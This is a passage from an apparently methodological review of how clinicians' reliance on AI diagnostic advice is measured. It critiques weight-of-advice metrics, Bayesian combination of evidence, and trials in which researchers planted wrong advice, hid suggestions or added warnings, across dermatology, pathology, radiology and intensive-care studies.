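The measured effect of advice also depends on which answer is used as the starting point. Participants in the ECG study gave a first answer, a second after seeing the AI's diagnosis and a third after reading an explanation. Campagner and colleagues conclude that explanations made self-anchoring worse. Among novices, the self-anchoring score (here a plain ratio, with 1 as the neutral point) was 0.51 for the diagnosis alone and 2.27 for the explanation. But their figures imply that they used the second answer, not the first, as the baseline for the explanation's effect. Novices agreed with the AI in 82% of cases after the diagnosis and 86% after the explanation, and Campagner and colleagues attribute switches in 4% of cases to explanations.

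By that stage, the novices who were easily persuaded had already switched. Those who were still wrong had just rejected the right diagnosis, so, unsurprisingly, most rejected it again. To find out whether explanations help, researchers would need to compare a group that sees only the diagnosis with one that sees the diagnosis and explanation together, and measure both from the first answer.

### Cases with more than two possible answers

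The patterns work best when there are only two possible answers. With more, a clinician can be wrong in several ways, and the pattern 000 can hide over-reliance. For example, a doctor might diagnose pneumonia in a patient with a blood clot in the lung, then switch to heart failure after the AI suggests it. The doctor has followed wrong advice, but RAIR and RSR both leave out the case because all three answers are wrong. On the dermatologists' slider, someone who starts at 50 on a benign lesion and moves to 80 after wrong advice also produces 000.

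A right answer can also become wrong without reliance on the AI. Von Felten and colleagues define over-reliance as changing a right answer after wrong advice. Their participants chose between three diseases, so a participant could correctly choose a cold, see the AI suggest dengue fever and switch to influenza. That change would fit the definition even though the participant didn't follow the AI.

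Researchers can handle both situations by recording, alongside the three digits, whether the first and final answers each matched the AI's diagnosis. They can then count every switch to the AI's diagnosis, including switches from one wrong answer to another.

When doctors list several possible diagnoses, they can add the AI's suggestion without giving up their own. RAIR is therefore worth computing twice, once for the whole list and once for the leading diagnosis, to separate doctors who noted the AI's suggestion from those who were convinced by it. In the kidney trial of GPT-5, which used top-3 accuracy, doctors corrected 85 of 178 correctable mistakes, a RAIR of 48%. This is not directly comparable with the dermatologists' 10%, because the dermatologists had to abandon one answer to accept the other.

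## Measure reliance when answers are probabilities

Scoring answers as right or wrong ignores small changes of mind. Suppose a dermatologist in the German experiment puts the slider at 30, sees advice of 83 and moves it to 45. If the lesion is malignant, the reliance pattern is 010, the same as for someone who left the slider at 30. Researchers who collect probabilities or other numbers can measure how far the answer moved.

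### Weight of advice

The usual measure is weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

For this dermatologist, the weight is (45 − 30) / (83 − 30) = 15 / 53 = 0.28, so the answer moved 28% of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means the answer didn't move, and a weight of 1 means it matched the advice. The weight is above 1 if the answer goes past the advice, and negative if it moves away from the advice. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) reports that the average weight in experiments on advice in general is commonly 0.2 to 0.3.

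Some researchers measure how close the final answer is to the advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that a final answer can be close to the advice because the person moved a long way toward it or because they started near it. Weight of advice is high in the first case and low in the second.

The formula fails when the first answer equals the advice, because it then divides by zero. It is also unstable when the two are close, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes. If the dermatologist starts at 81 and the advice is 83, finishing at 85 gives a weight of 2 and finishing at 79 gives −1. A few such small slider movements can dominate an average. Researchers can exclude cases with a gap below a minimum set in advance. They can also fit one regression line to all the cases, which gives small gaps less influence.

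The same average weight can also result from very different behaviour. Himmelstein and Budescu model people as either declining the advice, adopting it or compromising. An average of 0.3 could mean that every clinician moves 30% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's, or that three in ten copy the AI while the rest ignore it. In the second case, those three in ten would also copy the AI's mistakes in full, so papers should show the distribution of weights as well as the average.

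Finally, weight of advice does not reflect whether the advice was right. The dermatologist's 0.28 is the same whether the lesion is malignant, so raising the estimate helps, or benign, so raising it does harm. Researchers should report weight of advice separately for right and wrong advice, as Küper and colleagues did.

### Pathologists estimating tumour content

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a version of the measure that always lies between 0 and 1:

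normalised weight = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The normalised weight is also 0.28 for the move from 30 to 45, but it ignores direction. If a dermatologist responded to advice of 83 by moving from 30 down to 15, the normalised weight would be 0.18, which looks like mild reliance, while the ordinary weight would be −0.28.

In the experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They worked alone in the first round, then saw the same images with an AI's predictions after a two-week break. In both rounds, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. The experts' average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0 with the AI. Their average normalised weight was 0.51, and in a regression, their first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI's advice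 influenced the experts almost as much as their own first estimates did.

The design cannot establish that. A pathologist might estimate 30% in the first round and 40% two weeks later without looking at the AI's prediction of 50%. The normalised weight would still be 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. If pathologists' errors vary between readings as much as the AI's errors vary, and all these errors are independent, the average weight would be 0.5 even if nobody used the advice. The regression has a similar problem, because the AI's prediction and the second estimate both depend on how much tumour is in the image. The fall in average error suggests that the AI had some influence, but measuring that influence would require a group that repeated the task without AI.

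The paper also reports an automation bias rate of 7%. It counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the tumour content required for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, an expert who had been right at first followed the AI to a wrong answer. But the 560 include cases where this mistake was impossible because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The chance that a pathologist who was right at first will give in to a wrong recommendation must therefore be higher than 7%. The same calculation would give the German dermatologists a rate of 1.5% (82 of 5,352), although they gave up 14% of their right answers when the advice was wrong.

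In another 29 assessments, experts switched from a wrong answer to a right one by following the AI. Switches towards the AI led to a net loss of nine correct classifications, even though the average estimate became more accurate. A hospital that uses the estimates to decide which samples to sequence would need to know both results.

Time pressure did not change how often right answers became wrong, with 19 cases in each condition. The average error in those cases was larger under pressure (27.8 points against 19.4), but the cases were so few and the errors so varied that the difference could easily be chance. The normalised weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, which is less likely to be chance (*p* = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on the AI. It could also mean that rushed estimates vary more from one reading to the next, which would raise the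 weight by itself.

### How far a clinician should move

For a quantity such as tumour content, the ideal weight of advice is 0.5 if the two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, because the average is then the best guess. Probabilities of disease work differently because each is based on some evidence, and two independent pieces of evidence for the same conclusion are stronger together than either alone.

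Suppose 20% of patients like this one have a disease. A clinician examines the patient and estimates 30%, and the AI's estimate is 80%. Assume that both are well calibrated, so that 80% of the patients to whom the AI gives an 80% probability have the disease. Assume also that the two are independent given the truth, meaning that among patients with the disease, the clinician's estimate gives no clue to the AI's, and the same holds among patients without it. Bayes' rule then gives the combined probability, and it is easiest to apply using odds:

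- Before any evidence, the odds of disease are 20 / 80 = 0.25.
- The AI's odds are 80 / 20 = 4, so its evidence multiplies the odds by 4 / 0.25 = 16.
- The clinician's odds are 30 / 70 = 0.43.
- The combined odds are 0.43 × 16 = 6.9, which is a probability of 6.9 / 7.9, or about 87%.

The correct answer, 87.3%, is higher than the AI's 80% because the clinician's estimate of 30% is above the 20% starting point and so is also evidence of disease. The ideal weight of advice is (87.3 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 1.15. A clinician who moves from 30% to 80% has copied the AI's estimate but still underused the evidence. Some researchers cap weights at 1 to remove outliers. This hides the underuse, because a clinician who stops at 80% gets the same score as one who correctly continues to 87%.

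The ideal weight also depends on where the clinician starts. With the same patient group and the same AI estimate of 80%, it varies as follows:

| Clinician's first estimate | Ideal final estimate | Ideal weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 0.77 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.00 |
| 30% | 87% | 1.15 |
| 50% | 94% | 1.47 |
| 90% | 99% | −0.93 |

In the last row, a clinician who is 90% sure of disease sees an AI estimate of 80%. The clinician should become more certain, because 80% is still strong evidence of disease. This makes the weight negative, which researchers might easily mistake for distrust of the AI.

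All of these answers hold only if the clinician and the AI have independent evidence, but they often use the same image. If the AI's 80% comes partly from a shadow the clinician has already considered, multiplying the odds by 16 counts the shadow twice. Suppose the new part of the AI's evidence multiplies the odds by only 4. The combined odds are then 0.43 × 4 = 1.7, a probability of 63%, and the ideal weight falls to 0.66. If the AI's estimate contains nothing new, the clinician should stay at 30%. To judge whether clinicians moved too little or too far, researchers must therefore estimate how much of the evidence was shared.

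### Radiologists and overlapping evidence

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, first circulated in July 2023) tried this with 227 radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford, used a slider to give the probability of each finding, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Each X-ray came with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image model that used only the X-ray. The reference diagnosis was the average opinion of five chest specialists.

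To see how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of a patient, the researchers needed that opinion both with and without the AI. One group of 33 radiologists assessed 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. Another 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI, then assessed them again with it. The other 159 saw each patient only once, so they could not remember a case from an earlier session, but their answers could show only average effects.

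The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance on the two main findings. Their estimates were on average 18% closer to the AI's when they could see its predictions, so they were not ignoring it. Predictions close to zero helped them, but uncertain predictions in the middle of the range made their answers worse, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Extra information would not make a perfect Bayesian do worse on average for any range of predictions, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence badly.

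Agarwal and colleagues described how they combined it with an equation based on the logarithm of the odds:

log odds of final estimate = *b* × log of the AI's evidence + *d* × log odds of own estimate

The AI's evidence is the factor by which it multiplies the odds, such as the 16 in the earlier example. An ideal radiologist would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new. In the version that fitted best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. This version assumed that they treated the AI's evidence as independent of what they already knew. It fitted clearly better than two versions that allowed for some overlap.

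With these values, a radiologist in the earlier example would move from 30% to about 49%. The ideal answer was 87% if the evidence was independent and 63% if it was partly shared.

Underweighting the AI cannot by itself explain why uncertain predictions did harm, because a step in the right direction is an improvement even if it is too small. Ignoring the overlap, however, can send a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose a disease is present in 20% of patients, and a radiologist has noticed a shadow that usually leads the AI to predict 70%. If the AI predicts only 35%, the radiologist should lower their estimate, because the prediction suggests that the shadow is harmless. A radiologist who ignored the overlap would raise it, because 35% is above 20%. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that ignoring the overlap would move the estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In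 those assessments, seeing the AI's prediction made the radiologists' answers worse.

They then worked out who should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, one of the two main findings, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction, and the AI should decide the rest, where it is confident. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, far more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI.

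This division of labour depends on the particular AI and the radiologists' experience with it. A newer system that also used the clinical history would overlap differently with what radiologists know, and training might help them combine the evidence better. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they knew they were receiving only the difficult ones. The reference diagnosis was also only expert opinion, as it was for the dog X-rays.

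The estimates of *b* and *d* are better supported than the psychological explanation for them. Agarwal and colleagues say that the radiologists may have been reasoning correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked. If so, they would need better information about the AI, and practice in weighing evidence might do little.

### Which radiologists gained

About half of the radiologists (48%) did better with the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data to see whether those who improved had anything in common. Martin converted the probabilities into yes-or-no answers on 15 findings and measured how often they matched the specialists' reference. Average accuracy rose from 90.09% without the AI to 90.61% with it.

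Martin measured each radiologist's calibration by comparing average confidence with accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of 5 points. Among radiologists who were equally accurate without the AI, those whose gap was smaller by one standard deviation gained about 0.49 points more from using the AI, which is small in absolute terms but almost as large as the average gain. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those who were less accurate without the AI gained more.

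Calibration and gain are plausibly linked, because a radiologist who is too sure of a wrong answer will give the AI's evidence too little weight. Martin calculated accuracy and calibration from patients other than the one used to measure the gain, to avoid regression to the mean.

The evidence is still modest. The main result for calibration has a *p*-value of 0.026, but this rises to 0.24 with a finer measure that compares confidence and accuracy within ten bands. The analysis also shows only an association, so it does not prove that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use AI. A hospital could test that by randomly assigning some radiologists to receive such training.

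### Separating two sources of lost performance

Agarwal and colleagues needed thousands of readings to estimate their equation. For yes-or-no answers, researchers can use the full version of the framework by Guo and colleagues. It compares clinicians with an ideal decision-maker who has only the information available at the time, whereas the simplified version applied earlier to the dermatologists compared them with someone who always chose correctly. The full version also has this advantage over RAIR and RSR, which count every rejected right answer as an equal mistake, even if nobody could have known that the AI was right.

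In each of 100 hypothetical cases, a clinician and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, so exactly one of them is right. The image is clear in 60 cases, and the AI is right in 48 of them. The image is blurred in the other 40, and the AI is right in 12. The clinicians follow the AI in 30 cases, 20 clear and 10 blurred, and within each group they choose which cases to follow it in no better than chance.

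| Decision-maker | How often the AI is followed | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Better of "always AI" and "never AI" | 100 | 60 |
| Ideal | 60 (all the clear images) | 76 |
| Ideal, but limited to the clinicians' rate | 30 (all clear images) | 58 |
| Actual clinicians | 30 (20 clear, 10 blurred) | 48 |

The clinicians get 28 fewer answers right than the ideal decision-maker. Of these, 18 (76 − 58) are the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too rarely. The other 10 (58 − 48) are the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Encouraging the clinicians to use the AI more could reduce the first loss, while teaching them to be wary of it on blurred images would reduce the second. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the ideal decision-maker's improvement over the better fixed policy, here 76 − 60 = 16, so that researchers can compare experiments.

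The distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment in which laypeople answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Almost all of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

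In another experiment, laypeople tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than they were that even the ideal decision-maker barely improved on always following it. Researchers could therefore learn little about complementarity from that experiment, however the participants behaved. Researchers planning a clinical simulation can check for the same problem by calculating the ideal score from a pilot study.

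The ideal score is hard to estimate when every case is different. If each image appears only once, a computer can memorize the right answers and produce an ideal score that nobody could achieve in practice. Guo and colleagues therefore also group similar cases and test the resulting policy on held-out data, which gives a more cautious estimate. With only 24 lesions, as in the German experiment, the groups would be small and the estimate rough.

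Researchers also need to take care when applying the framework to probabilities, because its ideal decision-maker must choose either the clinician's estimate or the AI's. In the earlier example with independent evidence, it could choose 30% or 80% but never the correct 87%, so a clinician who combined the evidence well could score higher than the ideal. Researchers should instead compare clinicians with an ideal that can combine both estimates, as Agarwal and colleagues did.

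## Test what wrong advice does

Researchers who plant errors in AI advice want to know how much damage those errors do. The answer depends on the comparison they make.

### Harm and lost help

Suppose clinicians diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own, 85% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. They do 35 points worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, but only 20 of those points (70 − 50) are harm, meaning cases they would have diagnosed correctly without the AI. The other 15 (85 − 70) are lost help, meaning mistakes they would also have made on their own but that correct advice would have prevented.

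A study with no unaided answers can measure only the full 35-point difference. That difference could be all harm, if clinicians would have scored 85% alone, or all lost help, if they would have scored 50%. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs to know the harm, because its patients currently depend on unaided clinicians. The full difference matters more to a hospital that already uses the system and wants to know how much a faulty update would lower accuracy.

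*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compared wrong advice with right advice. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and the doctors could read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they chose. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that taught them to evaluate its output critically. Half the doctors received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

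Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The paper concludes that the errors lowered performance by inducing automation bias, but the trial had no group without AI, so some or all of the difference could come from the lack of correct advice rather than from doctors being misled. In the same team's other trial of AI-trained doctors, mentioned earlier, the group without AI scored only 42.6%, though those cases may have been harder. If doctors in the planted-error trial would also have scored well below 73.3% without AI, the advice improved their scores even with the errors.

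The 14-point difference probably understates the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations were sound. If the scores average all six cases and each error affected only the case it appeared in, the difference on the three cases with wrong advice was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the difference may have been about 40 points among those who read the advice. Both figures are rough. A doctor who noticed one planted error might also have stopped believing the sound advice, and only separate results for each case would show whether this happened.

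A 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA*, did measure unaided accuracy. It asked 457 hospital clinicians whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's respiratory failure. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. The 14.2-point gap between the two models was similar to the gap in Qazi and colleagues' trial, but here about 80% of it came from the biased model lowering accuracy.

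The 2.9-point estimate understates the help from right advice because the standard model made some mistakes. The Hospitalist reports that every clinician worked through two cases without AI before seeing six with it, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the comparison. Researchers can avoid this by presenting the cases with and without AI in random order.

### The hidden suggestion as a baseline

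Unaided accuracy shows how much wrong advice reduced the number of right answers, but not how many of the wrong answers came from the AI. Clinicians and AI systems often make the same mistake because they have the same evidence. To find out how often this happens, researchers can run the AI on every case and hide its suggestion in some of them.

Cusacovich and colleagues did this in their study of 13 family doctors from Madrid, described earlier. Each doctor held 20 consultations in April and May 2025. A program built on GPT-4o played the patient, answering questions and providing examination findings but no scans or laboratory results. A separate AI assistant, without access to the written case, listened to the conversation and suggested diagnoses, questions and examinations. Doctors could see its suggestions in 140 randomly assigned consultations but not in the other 120. After each consultation,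 the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses, and three other family doctors judged them without knowing which consultations had used AI.

| Result (adjusted) | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions shown | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis among up to three | 62.3% | 74.6% | 12.3 (2.7 to 22.6) |
| Right diagnosis listed first | 47.8% | 57.0% | 9.2 (−1.0 to 20.1) |
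| First diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion | 38.8% | 55.8% | 17.0 (−2.7 to 36.8) |

The assistant seems to have helped doctors get the right diagnosis onto their list. The doctors rated it highly, although their consultations took 11% longer with it. But they could not use reference works or internet searches in either condition, so the gain over ordinary practice would probably be smaller. The paper also reports much larger gains on hard cases but defines difficulty by the unassisted doctors' accuracy in the same study, so regression to the mean may explain those gains.

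The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations. Doctors who could see the suggestion put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who could not see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). At that rate, we would expect the first group to give the wrong diagnosis in about 21 of their 51 consultations even if they had ignored the advice, so the advice would account for only about 8 of the 29.

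The hidden suggestion is a better baseline than the doctors' overall error rate because it lets researchers count matches with the AI's wrong diagnosis in both groups. If the AI suggests pneumonia for a patient with a blood clot in the lung and the doctor diagnoses asthma, the doctor has made an error but did not get it from the AI. An error that matches the AI's may reflect over-reliance, but only the hidden suggestions show how many matches would have occurred anyway.

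The result is still inconclusive. The interval for the 17-point difference runs from a small reduction in matching, through no effect, to an increase that would nearly double the matching rate. It is this wide mainly because only consultations with a wrong suggestion count. By a standard formula, researchers would need about 130 of these in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 39% to 56%, and more if answers from the same doctor tend to be similar. At this assistant's error rate, that would take about 700 consultations.

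The published counts also allow a rough split between help and harm. If we assume that a right diagnosis always counted as a match when the AI was right, the doctors' first diagnoses were right in the following cases:

| | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| AI wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

Seeing a right suggestion raised accuracy by about 18 points, and seeing a wrong one lowered it by about 18. Doctors' overall accuracy improved because the AI was right more often than it was wrong. The sample is small and the calculation doesn't account for the same doctors answering more than once, but Cusacovich and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could do a fuller analysis.

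The table also shows why researchers should not rely only on comparing right with wrong advice among doctors who saw the AI. That gap is 70 points (82% against 12%), but there was a 35-point gap even when the suggestions were hidden, because cases that mislead the AI are also harder for doctors. Planting errors avoids this problem because researchers can give right and wrong advice on the same case, as Qazi and colleagues did.

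An older Japanese study found almost the same effect on how often doctors matched wrong advice. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, gave 22 doctors two minutes for each of 16 written cases. Half of the doctors also saw an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, which left out the right one in eight cases. In those eight, doctors who saw the list gave one of its wrong diagnoses 56% of the time, compared with 40% for doctors who didn't see it. As in Madrid, doctors would probably have made about 70% of the matching diagnoses without the advice.

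Harada and colleagues report a *p*-value below 0.001 for this difference, but their test treats 492 diagnoses from 22 doctors as independent. The gap across all 16 cases was widest among interns, most of whom said they looked at the AI's list before thinking of their own diagnoses. Most of the more senior doctors said they thought of their own first. This pattern fits the evidence that people follow advice more readily when they see it first, but only five interns took part.

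The Madrid study has a conflict of interest because one of its three authors is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant and provided the licence to use it. The blinded judges and public data are good safeguards. But the researchers did not register the study, so readers cannot check a registry to confirm that they chose top-3 accuracy as the main outcome before they saw the results. This is a concern because the improvement in top-1 accuracy was not statistically significant.

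### When advice steers the conversation

A hidden suggestion is a fair baseline only if the AI would have suggested the same thing to a doctor who could see the screen. In the Madrid study, the AI based its suggestions on the conversation, and doctors who could see them may have asked different questions as a result.

Suppose the assistant starts with the wrong diagnosis in two similar consultations. In one, the doctor sees a prompt to ask about recent travel, the patient mentions a trip to Ghana, and the assistant changes its suggestion to malaria, so the consultation no longer counts as having a wrong suggestion. In the other, the screen is hidden, the doctor doesn't ask about travel and the suggestion stays wrong, so the consultation does count. If this happens often, the wrong suggestions left in the visible group will be more misleading. Doctors in that group would then match wrong suggestions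 more often than doctors in the hidden group, even if the advice had no direct influence on their diagnoses.

Conversely, a doctor who sees a wrong suggestion may ask only about that disease, so the assistant never receives information that would change its suggestion. The advice causes this harm, but the comparison treats it as if the AI would have been wrong anyway. Doctors can also influence a hidden suggestion. If a doctor suspects asthma and asks several questions about wheezing, the assistant may suggest asthma because of those questions. Some of the 19 matches in the hidden group may therefore reflect the doctor's influence on the AI.

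The assistant was wrong about equally often in both groups (36% of consultations with the screen visible and 39% with it hidden). This is only mildly reassuring, because the cases it got wrong could still differ between the groups. An alternative is to count matches with wrong suggestions across all consultations, which gives 29 of 140 (21%) with the screen visible and 19 of 120 (16%) with it hidden. This keeps the randomised groups intact, but the AI's suggestions still depend on the conversation.

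A better design would let every consultation run for a few minutes without advice, save the AI's suggestion at that point, and then show it to half of the doctors. If researchers classify cases by the saved suggestion, the decision to show it cannot affect which cases count.

### Unsafe doses in a mock ward

Planted errors can also be wrong doses. In the mock intensive care ward described earlier, Festor and colleagues always made the first of the six recommendations safe, so that doctors would begin with some trust in the system. The doctors chose a dose before seeing each recommendation and again afterwards.

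The abstract reports that clinicians rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, but the 92% includes cases in which doctors asked for a senior colleague's opinion, while the 29% counts only the doses they said they would stop. Since doctors asked for a senior colleague's opinion after 36% of safe recommendations, the equivalent figure for safe advice must be between 36% and 65%. The fair comparison is 83% with 29%, as given earlier.

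Doctors who stop 83% of unsafe recommendations could still make many unnecessary stops in practice, where unsafe recommendations may be much rarer than the one-third in the study. Suppose a real system made 10 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000 and doctors reacted the same way. They would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe recommendations and 287 of the 990 safe ones, so 97% of their stops would block safe recommendations. Doctors might become less suspicious as they used such a system, but they might then miss more unsafe doses.

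An extreme dose may also influence doctors who would never give it. After unsafe advice, doctors changed their own dose of the blood-pressure drug by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice, partly because the unsafe doses were further from what they had chosen. But weight of advice, which allows for that distance, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. The doctors who were influenced most by unsafe advice tended to ask for a senior opinion, which could limit the harm.

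In one of the two unsafe scenarios, the researcher playing the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but studies in which clinicians work alone at a computer cannot detect it.

### What doctors looked at

The doctors in the mock ward also wore eye-tracking glasses. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Doctors fixated on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Festor and colleagues report that doctors did not look back at the patient's chart or the monitor significantly more often after unsafe advice.

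The screen also displayed four kinds of explanation, such as the factors that had most influenced the recommendation. People who favour explanations hope that doctors will use them to find flaws in the AI's reasoning. Doctors who did this should have looked at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe. The average number of fixations per explanation was 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. Nagendran and colleagues found no clear difference, but they acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect one reliably, so the result is only weak evidence that doctors ignored the explanations.

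Eye-tracking worked for only 19 of the 38 doctors. Six of the 19 were senior, compared with about half of the full group, so the results mainly describe junior doctors. The number of fixations did not predict how far doctors moved towards the advice, and doctors did not look more at the explanations they rated as more useful. Eye-tracking records where someone looked but not why, since a long look could mean suspicion, confusion or surprise at an unusual number. It can add detail to a study of reliance, but researchers still need to record decisions before and after the advice.

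### Explanations, warnings and withheld advice

The 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations more directly. Half of the clinicians saw heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Bone density has nothing to do with whether a patient has pneumonia, so this should have been a clear warning. Accuracy still fell by about 9 points with explanations, compared with 11.3 points without them, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

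Heat maps are hard to interpret, and written explanations can make wrong advice more harmful. They did so for members of the public in the melanoma experiment described earlier. Xu, who worked on that study, suggests in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as further evidence that the AI is right.

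Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about AI advice in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw no warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

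This is encouraging, though the true benefit could be small. The trial also can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light helped, and the overall score doesn't show whether doctors rejected more of the errors or accepted more of the sound advice. Planted errors may make this kind of warning look more effective than it is. ChatGPT did not make these mistakes itself, so other language models may have spotted them easily. If several models make the same unplanted mistake, the light could stay green when the doctor most needs a warning. A trial using errors the AI made on its own would be a harder test.

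Another option is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians who chose treatments for patients with respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI, then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other, the researchers withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and showed a message saying the model was deferring to the clinician. They used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so a real system would probably do worse.

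The table covers only the diagnoses for which the researchers classified the AI's prediction as potentially harmful.

| | Accuracy | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

(The last two columns are shares of the decisions in which the patient did not need, or did need, the treatment.)

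Withholding wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The paper's full title says that the method "increases false negatives", which is true compared with no AI, but missed treatments were about as common when the wrong predictions were shown. For these patients, missing a treatment may be more dangerous than giving an unneeded one, so the recovery in accuracy could make the method look safer than it is.

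Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had to confirm that it was not. They may also have concentrated on the diagnoses for which they saw a prediction. But the cases without AI always came first, and missed treatments rose by about 10 points in both groups afterwards, so clinicians may simply have become less thorough as the survey went on. A third group that worked without AI throughout would show whether this happened and give a firmer estimate of the 12-point loss of accuracy from wrong predictions.

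Missed treatments rose by 13 points when predictions were withheld from clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, but by only 2 points among those who had. Experience may have taught the second group what the message meant. But they were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare these groups.

A practical lesson from the trial is that researchers who use hidden suggestions as a baseline should not tell clinicians that the AI is withholding a suggestion, because the message itself could change what they decide.

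### Whether feedback corrects wrong advice

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians notice that an AI is faulty when they see what happens to their patients. It reports two online experiments, with 105 and 118 people who said they were doctors. Each participant saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

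The labels did not affect recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
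| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

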